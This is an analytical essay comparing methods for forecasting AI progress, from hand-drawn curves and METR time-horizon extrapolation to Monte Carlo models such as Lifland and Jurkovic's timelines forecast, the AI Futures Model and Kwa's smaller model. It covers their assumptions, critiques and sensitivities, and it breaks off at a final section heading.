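The commenter empiko had expected the post to conclude that random lines are as much nonsense as simple formulas. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, empiko argued that no theory guarantees further gains from the next tenfold increase in computing power and data. If that is right, it counts against both drawn and fitted curves, and dynomight has shown only that fitting a formula is no better than drawing a curve by hand.

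A formula is still useful for checking a drawing. Going from 20 minutes to a month of 167 working hours takes about nine doublings. A curve that starts in mid-2025 and crosses in 2033, the median for one month, therefore has an average doubling time of about ten months. At the seven-month pace that Kwa and colleagues had measured, the crossing would come in 2030 for one month, 2032 for a working year and 2034 for ten working years. The medians over all 50 curves are later in every case, so together the curves amount to a forecast of a slowdown. Reading "one month" as a calendar month, with nights and weekends included, would narrow the gap, but the medians would still be later than the trend implies.

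The table does not show that directly, and it is easy to miss while drawing. Someone who meant to predict a continuing trend could use the same arithmetic to find out that their curves were too flat.

### Whether the curves match the beliefs

One reader thought the exercise was a roundabout way of restating an opinion, such as 40% for the present trend and 20% for a modest slowdown. The blogger agreed but found it easier to imagine one possible future at a time. The reader did not see how anyone could pick a future at random without first having a distribution.

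Percentages like these don't specify a distribution over paths. A forecaster who gives 20% to "a modest slowdown" has not yet decided whether that means a one-month horizon in 2032 or in 2040. They have to decide when they draw ten different slowdowns, and the dates in the table come from such decisions. The objection would be stronger against a forecaster who already had a probability for every year and every threshold, because drawing curves could only add errors to those probabilities.

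A participant in a 2026 discussion of the forecast raised the more practical worry that people may spread their curves evenly over everything that could happen. There may be dozens of ways for AI to advance quickly, but it feels a little stupid to draw ten more fast curves on top of the first. For example, somebody who believes there is a 60% chance of a crossing between 2028 and 2031, but spaces 50 curves evenly over the 20 years from 2028 to 2047, will get only 20% for those four years.

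The blogger agreed that seeing the whole set could cause this problem, and said that the tool showed only one curve at a time so that users would draw each future independently, without thinking about how the collection looked. The critic had used the same tool and had kept thinking about the earlier curves anyway. Hiding the curves makes them harder to compare, but users can still remember them, and the tool doesn't show whether a user has managed to ignore them.

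The published percentiles give a rough check on how evenly the original fifty curves are spaced. At the one-month threshold, the crossings bunch together early, with about five a year between the 10th percentile and the median and fewer than three a year between the median and the 90th percentile. At the one-year threshold they are more even, at about 3.3 a year and then 2.7. They are also nearly even at the ten-year threshold, but this is poor evidence because the window cuts off almost half the curves. An even spread could come from a drawing habit or from real uncertainty about the date, and the crossing dates alone can't distinguish the two.

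In the same discussion, the blogger conceded that the curves might not have matched their author's beliefs, and said the small number of accelerating curves was a valid example of this. By April 2026 the best 80% horizon was already about three hours, and Kinniment and colleagues reported further rapid improvement that November.

The table is quite sensitive to such an omission. Suppose dynomight had added ten steep curves, each reaching a one-month horizon by September 2028 and a ten-year horizon soon afterwards. The chance of a one-month horizon by then would rise from about 10% (five curves in 50) to 25% (15 in 60). The median date for a ten-year horizon, over all the curves, would move from the late 2040s to about 2042. The chance of a ten-year horizon by 2050 would change much less, from 54% to 62%.

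Adding curves is also the simplest way to change the weights. The Hacker News commenter keeganpoppen, in the copy on frontpage, objected to the equal weights and suggested deliberately choosing how many curves of each shape to include. The weights would then reflect a considered judgement, but this would bring back the percentages that drawing was meant to replace. A forecaster could instead draw the curves one by one, sort them into groups afterwards, and check whether the size of each group seems right. If only three of the fifty curves accelerate and that seems too few, the forecaster has found an inconsistency that neither drawing curves nor choosing percentages would have revealed alone.

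### The shape of the chart

Another Hacker News commenter, Fraterkes, objected that the result depends entirely on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the chart ran to 2200 instead of 2050, a person could draw the same lines across it and find them just as plausible, but every crossing would come much later.

A commenter called myrmidon agreed that both axes matter but thought there was a defensible way to choose them. Myrmidon suggested picking scales on which the existing data look straight, then setting the width of the horizontal axis so that a straight continuation reaches the threshold at its middle. In the copy of the exchange on frontpage, Fraterkes then conceded that the criticism had not been fair, though Fraterkes's opinion of the post did not improve much.

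The concession may have been too generous. Myrmidon's rule stops a forecaster from choosing an absurd axis, but it also leaves equal room for crossings before and after the trend date. A forecaster who tends to spread curves across the available space will therefore get a median close to that date, whatever they believe. A single chart also cannot follow the rule for three thresholds, because the straight line reaches each of them in a different year.

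The choice of vertical axis can matter even more. If the time horizon has just risen from 10 minutes to 20 in seven months, a straight line on a logarithmic axis doubles it every seven months and reaches 167 hours in a little over five years. A straight line on an ordinary axis adds ten minutes every seven months and takes about 580 years. METR's measurements have been close to straight on a logarithmic axis for years, so past data can rule out the line on the ordinary axis. The data are less useful for choosing between a straight line on the logarithmic axis and one that bends gently upwards, and small bends lead to large differences by 2035.

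Several readers suggested drawing on more than one chart. One wondered whether using both a logarithmic and an ordinary axis would give better results. Another proposed plotting the same progress in different units, such as transistors, speed and cost for computer chips, and extending each plot separately. The forecasts should roughly agree, and where they don't, one of the plots rests on a hidden assumption. A forecaster could also vary the horizontal axis by drawing one set of curves on a chart that ends in 2040 and another on a chart that ends in 2100. If the two sets gave different chances of a crossing by 2035, the difference would come from the chart's end date, since the question is the same.

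### How long is a month?

dynomight's post gives the thresholds as one month, one year and ten years, without converting them into hours. METR's convention is to count working time. Kwa and colleagues, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, took one month to be 167 work hours and found that a simple extrapolation would reach it between late 2028 and early 2031. A calendar month, counting every hour of the day and night, has about 730 hours.

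To see how much this matters, take exponential growth from a starting horizon H₀ with d doublings a year:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(dt).

The horizon reaches a threshold L after

t = log₂(L / H₀) / d

years. In April 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon of about three hours. From there it takes 5.8 doublings to reach 167 hours and 7.9 to reach 730.

| Meaning of "one month" | Doubling every 7 months | Every 6 months | Every 131 days |
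|---|---|---|---|
| 167 working hours | September 2029 | March 2029 | May 2028 |
| 730 calendar hours | November 2030 | April 2030 | February 2029 |

At two doublings a year, a curve reaches the calendar month about 13 months after the working month. The gap is also 2.1 doublings for one year and for ten years, because a calendar year is a little over four times as long as a working year.

The definition affected the 2026 debate about whether dynomight's forecast had been too slow. The participant who worried about evenly spaced curves still thought the forecast was fine, based on a calculation that used 730 hours for a month. Reaching one month by October 2028, shortly after the table's 10th percentile, would take 3.2 doublings a year, or one every 3.75 months, which the participant thought was almost twice the real pace. The horizon would also reach one month by then if it had started at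 24 hours instead of three, or if there were smaller errors in both the starting horizon and the doubling rate, such as six hours and 2.8 doublings a year.

If a month is instead counted as 167 hours, reaching one month by October 2028 takes only 2.3 doublings a year, or one every 5.2 months. This is slower than the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated for its 50% horizon since 2023, so progress could slow somewhat and still reach the threshold by then. The table's chance of roughly one in ten therefore looks much too low, and the blogger's admission about acceleration was justified.

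The definition would change the original results too. If dynomight meant working hours, a calendar month is about 60% of the way up the chart from the one-month line to the one-year line, and reading the table as calendar months would make the median about two years too early.

The term "one-month horizon" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify a success rate. The range from late 2028 to early 2031 was for a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons are four to six times shorter. One person could use the term to mean 167 hours at 50% success, and another could use it to mean 730 hours at 80%. The two readings are more than four doublings apart, or about two and a half years at seven months per doubling.

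Choosing which task length matters is harder than converting it into hours. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argues that AGI would have to be able to invent important new ideas, which takes people at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD. By that standard, it argues, the METR trend suggests human-level AI between about mid-2030 and 2040.

In its January 2026 note, METR called it "fraught" to speculate about what an AI with a horizon of months or years could do. The types of task that the measure covers are not precisely defined at that length, and reasonable ways of extending the task set could produce quite different trends. METR gives the example of collaboration, which most months-long work requires but the self-contained tasks leave out.

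This is especially a problem for the ten-year threshold. Few people spend ten years alone on one task, and an employer would usually divide that much work among a team. Ten people might finish in a little over a year. If ten copies of an AI with a one-year horizon could share the work in the same way, the relevant figure in dynomight's table would be 88% by 2050 instead of 54%.

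## Simulations that extend one measured trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which prompted dynomight's drawings, also counts trajectories, but a program generates them. It came out in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligent AI. It extends the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers. Each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

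### One simulated trajectory

Every run starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program then draws a doubling time from a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The median is about 4.5 months, and 80% of the draws fall between 2.5 and 9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose these values by weighing METR's seven-month doubling time against a faster trend since 2024 that rested on few data points.

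For the shape of the curve, Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in a superexponential run, and 10% more in a subexponential run.

The program also draws a threshold, for which dynomight used a range of one month to ten years. That range roughly spans the two forecasters' medians, but each forecaster allowed for much more uncertainty. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 4,000 hours, or two working years. Lifland's was ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought that an AI able to do six-month tasks from real jobs could probably automate large coding projects, but set a higher threshold on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real jobs and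 its human testers were not top experts.

With Lifland's central values, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to 20,000 working hours, which takes 16.3 doublings. The program then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, shortens the wait because AI will speed up AI research, and subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better models than they have released.

| Step | Exponential | Superexponential |
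|---|---|---|
| Reach a ten-year horizon | 73 months | 37 months |
| Add time to become fast and cheap | 77 months | 41 months |
| Allow for faster research | 40 months | 21 months |
| Subtract the lead of unreleased models | 39 months | 20 months |
| Date, counting from April 2025 | July 2028 | December 2026 |

The first two rows count months of progress at the 2024 pace. For the third, Lifland assumed that AI would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Software accounts for half of AI progress in the model. The other half comes from computing power, which AI does not speed up. The software speedup makes even the "exponential" path bend upwards when plotted against calendar time.

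### From runs to a probability

The program repeats the process with new draws, and the share of resulting dates that fall in a given year is the estimated probability for that year. With Lifland's original settings, the median was August 2027, and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. In about 55% of the runs, a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027.

Lifland used 5,000 runs to compare later versions of the model, so the sampling error in the probability for any one year is at most about 1.4 percentage points. The forecast depends far more on the distributions that Lifland and Jurkovic entered.

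Lifland placed more weight on a second model, which starts with the date when AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds the time needed to close several gaps between those tasks and the real job, such as handling large codebases and working without ready-made tests. The program samples these times with a positive correlation, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too. If it sampled them independently, long and short times would cancel out more often, and the forecast would look too certain. The model's median was December 2028 with Lifland's estimates and 2032 with those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

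### Why shrinking doubling times dominate

Let t₁ be the length of the first doubling and d the factor by which each later doubling shrinks, which is 0.9 here. The time needed for n doublings is

t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … + t₁dⁿ⁻¹ = t₁(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

As n grows, dⁿ approaches zero, so the total approaches t₁ / (1 − d). When d is 0.9, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029, even before the program adjusts for faster research.

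| Doublings | Time horizon | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 months | 22.5 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 29 months | 45 months |
| 20 | about 130 working years | 40 months | 90 months |
| 30 | about 134,000 working years | 43 months | 135 months |
| Unlimited | Infinite | 45 months | Never |

Near the end of such a curve, the choice of threshold has little effect on the time needed to reach it. The next table gives the time needed to reach Lifland's median threshold and the two ends of the 80% interval, before any adjustments.

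| Threshold | Superexponential | Exponential | Subexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28 months | 42 months | 65 months |
| 10 years | 37 months | 73 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 years | 41 months | 104 months | 365 months |

Raising the threshold from one month to 1,200 years delays the superexponential path by only 13 months but the exponential path by more than five years. In this simplified version, after 41 months every superexponential path has crossed the threshold and none of the others has. The probability at that point is therefore 45%, the weight Lifland gave to superexponential growth.

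Varying the doubling time blurs this boundary, because an exponential path with fast doublings can overtake a superexponential one with slow doublings. On a superexponential path, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 months if the first doubling takes 2.5 months, and after 90 months if it takes nine.

The result is also sensitive to how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Changing the reduction from 10% to 5% would move the point at which the trend reaches infinity from 45 months to 90, and changing it to 15% would move it to 30. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said the original choice of 0.9, which corresponds to the 10% reduction, was crude and had simply seemed reasonable. The April version used that value in every superexponential run. When Lifland later added uncertainty about it, the median moved by only a month, but varying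 the value around 0.9 does not test whether 0.9 is a good central value.

### The starting horizon

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs about AI, published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon. The formula t₁ / (1 − d) contains only the first doubling time and the shrinking factor, so an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes.

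Starting at a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds adds almost 36 doublings, which delays the crossing of a finite threshold such as a ten-year horizon. The delay is about 13 years on the exponential path but, surprisingly, only eight months on the superexponential one.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should also have a longer doubling time. The whole curve should therefore shift to the right, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. In the nanosecond case, the first doubling would then take about 16 years, and the horizon would reach infinity after about 163 years.

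That answers the nanosecond example well, but it limits how useful the program is for sensitivity analysis. Changing one input at a time is misleading when the inputs depend on each other, so a user who lowers the starting horizon in the code has to know to raise the doubling time too.

titotal also objected that the program treated the 15 minutes as exact. AI Futures Project replied that adding uncertainty would have little effect, and the arithmetic supports this. Starting at 30 minutes instead brings the ten-year horizon forward by 4.5 months on the exponential path and by less than one month on the superexponential path.

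### Running the model backwards

Another test was to extend the simulated curves into the past and compare them with METR's measurements. With the forecasters' median settings, titotal found that the superexponential curve fitted the earlier models badly. The formula for faster research also gave values below one for past years, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down, whereas Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by 3% to 30%.

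The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the part of the research speed multiplier above one to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway through a run, research was therefore 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87 times. In the worked example, correcting the bug moved the exponential path's date from July 2028 to May 2029 and the superexponential path's from December 2026 to May 2027. In the full simulation, it moved the median by nine months.

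The corrected superexponential path also fits the past much better, though the exponential path fits the earliest models worse. AI Futures Project attributes the good fit largely to luck, because nobody had run the model backwards before publishing it. That test, which a critic ran in their spare time, could have caught a nine-month error.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, partly in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change, which accounted for diminishing returns to software research, moved the median by 13 months. Another change made superexponential growth more likely to begin as the time horizon rises. Together, the May revisions moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the bug moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

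Some of titotal's complaints concerned the second model, for which Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores after guessing the highest score AI could reach. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. AI Futures Project defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement, but largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and dropped it from its next model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new model predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did.

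### How much the data can support

titotal's more basic objection was that METR's data could not justify the superexponential curve. To show this, titotal fitted two curves with three adjustable parameters each. Both matched the past about equally well, but one had an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other had a horizon of only a few months. AI Futures Project agreed that many different futures fit the same data.

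Curves that are hard to tell apart early on can lead to very different dates. Suppose that each doubling takes 1.9% less time than the one before, instead of 10%. With the same first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2045 instead of 2029. After five doublings, however, the two curves are only about three months apart, a difference that measurement noise or the release date of a single model could hide.

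Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that, leaving aside any feedback from AI to AI research, it was unreasonable to assign a probability of more than about 5% to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Lifland mostly agreed about the data, but replied that the 45% came mainly from conceptual reasons for expecting doublings to get easier. AI Futures Project later wrote that 45% had been too low.

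One of these reasons is that an AI better than people at every task should have an infinite time horizon. This means that the AI's success rate never falls below the chosen level, however long the task would take a human, but not that it can solve every conceivable problem. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, its horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

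The original forecast was more cautious about this argument. METR counts an AI's successes and failures without comparing them with a human's, so if the AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite even if it beats people at every length. AI Futures Project now considers an infinite horizon more likely, partly because its definition gives the AI more working time and computing power for longer tasks. It still allows for a finite but extremely long horizon.

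The other argument is that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction. These skills help with many tasks at once and with many steps within each task. Hilton did not accept that such general skills let people do projects of any length. titotal doubted that the pattern would apply to language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

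Lifland tried to quantify the intuition by estimating how hard different jumps are, before working out what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing the jump from one week to four weeks with the jump from one year to four years implied a d of about 0.7. If these values applied from the start and the first doubling took 4.5 months, the time horizon would become infinite after 64 months and 15 months, respectively. By Lifland's estimates, a single constant factor makes growth accelerate too early and not sharply enough later.

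The conceptual arguments make it plausible that growth will eventually be superexponential, but they do not establish when the acceleration will become large enough to affect a forecast for 2027. Growth could stay close to exponential for many more doublings and still reach infinity. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether somebody with different intuitions could just as reasonably predict that growth will reach infinity in 2045. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem until forecasters agree on which trend to extend and how.

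Future data could still help, because the curve of success against task length should get flatter if AI systems are becoming better at long tasks in particular. Lifland expects this flattening but said in the interview that it did not seem to be happening yet.

### A flawed model or none

titotal thought that people should not base major decisions on a model without strong theoretical support or a good fit to existing data, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to a model is unaided intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, faces a large cost now and benefits spread over a career. Ignoring AGI when making that choice amounts to assuming that it is far away. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter either, because it could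 mean spreading the probability evenly over the next 1,000 years or giving some weight to AI executives who expect AGI soon.

The exchange over the bug supports this defence. titotal could run the formula for faster research backwards because Lifland and Jurkovic had published it. Critics could not have tested a bare statement of a 55% chance by 2027 in this way. Building the model also changed Lifland's mind. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled moving from a median date for AGI in the mid-2030s, a year before publication, to about 2031 after the work on the forecast and METR's new data.

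But the simulation can't make its most important input, the weight given to each growth shape, more reliable. Lifland said in the same interview that superexponential growth had seemed right but many other people disagreed, so the two main shapes got similar weights. Dynomight made the same kind of judgement by drawing more curves of one type than another. Someone who disagrees with the weights can at least change them in the code. In a comment on titotal's critique, Lifland estimated that a reader who ruled out superexponential growth, except from AI's effect on research, would still get a chance of more than 10% by the end of 2027.

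### The date in the story

The word "scenario" can mean one of thousands of simulated paths or a detailed story such as *AI 2027*, in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. That date isn't the median of either simulation, and it was earlier than the authors' own medians at publication. After considering factors outside the models, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028, and Lifland had a median of 2030.

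The authors had disclosed part of this in the first footnote on the story's front page, which says that the scenario "depicts something like our mode" (reproduced in a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*). The mode, the most likely single year, can fall well before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In Lifland's original time-horizon simulation, the modal year was 2026, the median was August 2027, and one run in ten finished after 2039. A reader who mistakes the mode for the median will think that the authors expected the milestone sooner than they did.

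The story's date also came partly from the order the authors worked in. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but this median had moved later by the time they published. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story. The team finished the timelines forecast late in the project, and it mainly explained their reasoning. They did not base the story on the simulation's central path.

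A chart published with the story made the confusion worse. It showed a rising time horizon on which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, but the simulation used 10%. A coding error also made the curve bend differently from how it was described. Kokotajlo and a co-author, Scott Alexander, later compared new AI models with this curve and took the match as weak evidence for their forecast. AI Futures Project apologised for the error, but pointed out that the simulation's central path predicted lower horizons for 2025 than the chart showed, so the new models would have looked further ahead of schedule on a correct chart.

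Even a story whose date matched the median would be atypical in some respects. Lifland gave the example of a very surprising event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the likelier option will leave it out every month, but the chance of five years without such an event is only 16%. The story also needs details that its authors thought unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in it.

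## Simulations built from a model of AI research

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation extended one measured trend. Two later models simulate the process behind the trend, in which companies put staff and computing power into AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does more of the research. The trajectories are counted as before, and the forecasters set the weights indirectly, by choosing the distributions from which a program draws the model's parameters.

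### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the larger of the two, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It tracks progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling the computation therefore counts as the same amount of progress as doubling the efficiency.

The first of the model's three stages ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecaster guesses what 80% time horizon such an AI would need, and the model extends METR's time-horizon trend to find the effective compute at which AI would reach it. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Limits on chips, investment and hiring slow that growth, while AI's help with research speeds it up. The time-horizon trend can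 be superexponential, with each doubling taking less effective compute than the one before.

The middle stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. From then on, AI systems improve themselves. In some runs they reach superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power is available.

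As in Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation, the program draws new parameter values for every run. Only some of these values are based on data, and AI Futures Project calls the rest intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland each supplied their own, so the same formulas produce a different forecast for each.

### Adjusting the output

With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030, but Lifland's own median was mid-2032. Most of the difference was an allowance for mistakes that nobody had found yet, and some was for shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. Lifland also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Lifland chose later dates partly because of experience with the previous model, when Lifland had also picked a later date than the model's and that date looked better by December 2025.

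Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was at most five years away conflicted with a wish to err on the side of caution, so Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution. The wider distribution gives about a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and about a 6% chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2050.

Brendan Halstead joined them as a forecaster for an August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to AI Futures Project, Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, then reweighted the simulated runs to make the dates of later milestones consistent with the lower figures.

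If we use only the 2030 figures, each run that crosses by January 2030 gets a weight of 60/70, or about 0.86, and every other run gets 40/30, or about 1.33. The effective number of runs falls by less than 5%, so the estimate becomes hardly any noisier. But the ten-point cut in the probability, from 70% to 60%, came from Halstead's judgement.

### Kwa's smaller model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, first author of the paper that introduced the time horizon, described a much simpler model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its milestone is also different: AI can do 99% of the work in AI research and development. Two equations generate each trajectory:

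S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f(t) = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value or range |
|---|---|---|
| S | Efficiency of AI software; S′ is its rate of increase | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold yearly until 2029; growth then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |
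| f | Share of research tasks that AI can do | 0.25 to 0.5 in January 2026 |
| α | Returns to extra labour | α / (α + ζ) is 0.12 to 0.35 |
| ζ | Returns to extra computing power | α + ζ is 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly further software gains get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| v | How readily capability turns into automation | 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |

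In the equation for S′, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The equation leaves out the AI's own labour because Kwa assumes that people are always the slower part. Labour and computing power together give the amount of research, and β determines how much that research achieves.

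Dividing the equation by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, which equals the amount of research divided by S^β. Once efficiency has risen a thousandfold, maintaining the same growth rate takes about eight times as much research if β is 0.3, and a thousand times as much if β is 1.

In the equation for f, σ is the logistic function from METR's time horizon calculation, and C × S is effective compute. Multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v) raises AI's share of the tasks from 50% to 73%. Kwa's range for 1/v puts that factor between 4.5 and 67.

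The median date for 99% automation is late 2032 in Kwa's summary and mid-2032 in the list of findings. The graphs show 40 trajectories, most of which reach that level by the early to mid-2030s. Each trajectory represents 2.5 percentage points, and estimating the chance for a single year by counting them has a sampling margin of up to about 15 points either way.

Kwa made several assumptions that delay the date. The share of automated tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, whereas the AI Futures Model uses a curve that levels off at 105%, so that AI can do all the coding at some finite level of capability. Kwa also rules out superexponential growth in time horizons and assumes that no amount of work on one task can make up for too little on another. Another assumption, that unlimited computing power would give unlimited progress, makes the date earlier. Kwa thinks this matters little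 because the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period.

### Which parameters move the date

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model concerns one parameter, which sets how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. It serves the same purpose as the shrinking factor in Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation, but the model measures each doubling in effective compute rather than months. According to Kwa, changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate it precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

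The effect depends on the other settings, so the 21-year difference does not always hold. When Kokotajlo switched from superexponential to exponential growth in December 2025 and kept everything else the same, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which matched the more recent trend, it arrived in 2030 even with exponential growth.

Kokotajlo also wondered whether the other settings should have stayed the same. Someone who prefers an exponential trend, on which the horizon never becomes infinite, may have to interpret the horizon differently, which would also change the horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

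Kwa's model does not use the time horizon. For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa fixed one parameter at a time, drew all the others from their usual distributions, and recorded the median year of 99% automation. Higher values of β and 1/v delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects.

A shortcut shows why 1/v is so powerful. In January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If it kept growing at that pace, the time from an automated share f₀ to 99% would be

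years = (1/v) × (ln 99 − ln(f₀ / (1 − f₀))) / ln 13.

| 1/v | Starting from 25% automation | Starting from 50% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 (middle of the range) | 6.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | 9.3 years | 7.5 years |

The shortcut leaves out the speedup from automation and the slower growth in staff and computing power after 2029. Even so, moving across Kwa's range for 1/v nearly triples the wait, while moving across the disputed estimates of how much AI can automate today changes it by about a fifth.

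The balance between α and ζ makes little difference because labour and computing power both grow quickly in the model. Automation multiplies the labour, and computing power grows independently of the AI. If either stayed constant, the balance would matter much more.

Kwa gives the growth rate of software efficiency in January 2026 a single value, so the sensitivity analysis does not cover it. If efficiency were growing threefold a year instead of fivefold, and 1/v were in the middle of its range, the wait from 37.5% automation would be 7.1 years instead of 5.7. Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties about timelines, so fixing this value makes the forecast look more certain than Kwa is.

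Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The median moves past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, and a β of 0.9 moves it only to 2034. These results are better evidence about what the equations imply than about the world, because Kwa took the parameter ranges from "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". The model is also hard to test against the past, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

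### Dependence between parameters

Kwa's program draws the parameters independently, so a high value for one doesn't make a high value for another any more likely. This matters most for unlikely dates. According to Kwa, a trajectory generally needs both a high β and a high 1/v to cross after 2036. If the distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, about 4% of draws have a β above 0.9 and about 10% have a 1/v above 3.6. Both happen in 0.4% of runs when the draws are independent, but they would happen together in 4% of runs if every run with a β above 0.9 also had a 1/v above 3.6.

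There is reason to expect some correlation between the parameters. If AI turned out to be good at tidy benchmark problems but poor at real research, a given gain in capability would automate less research, and further software gains might also be harder to find. Independent draws mostly pair an unfavorable value of one parameter with a near-average one of the other, so the simulated dates cluster too closely around the median.

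Dependence between inputs can also narrow the spread of a forecast. In Kwa's equations, the log-odds of automation rise each year by v multiplied by the growth in the logarithm of effective compute. If surveys established how fast automation was rising, this product would have to match them, so a high v would require slow growth in effective compute. A program that drew the two independently would produce many runs in which both were high or both were low, making the forecast wider than the evidence justified.

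The AI Futures Model includes some of these connections, such as a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. In 17% of Lifland's December runs, better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research take less than about 70% as long as the one before. This is true of 35% of the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Runs in which the coder arrives early therefore also tend to progress quickly to superintelligence.

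Kokotajlo was not sure this is right. If the Automated Coder arrives late, companies will have built huge amounts of computing power by then, and progress afterwards could be extremely fast. The correlation would then reverse for late dates. The correlation has little effect on the median date of either milestone, but a large effect on the chance that both arrive within a year of each other.

### When two models agree

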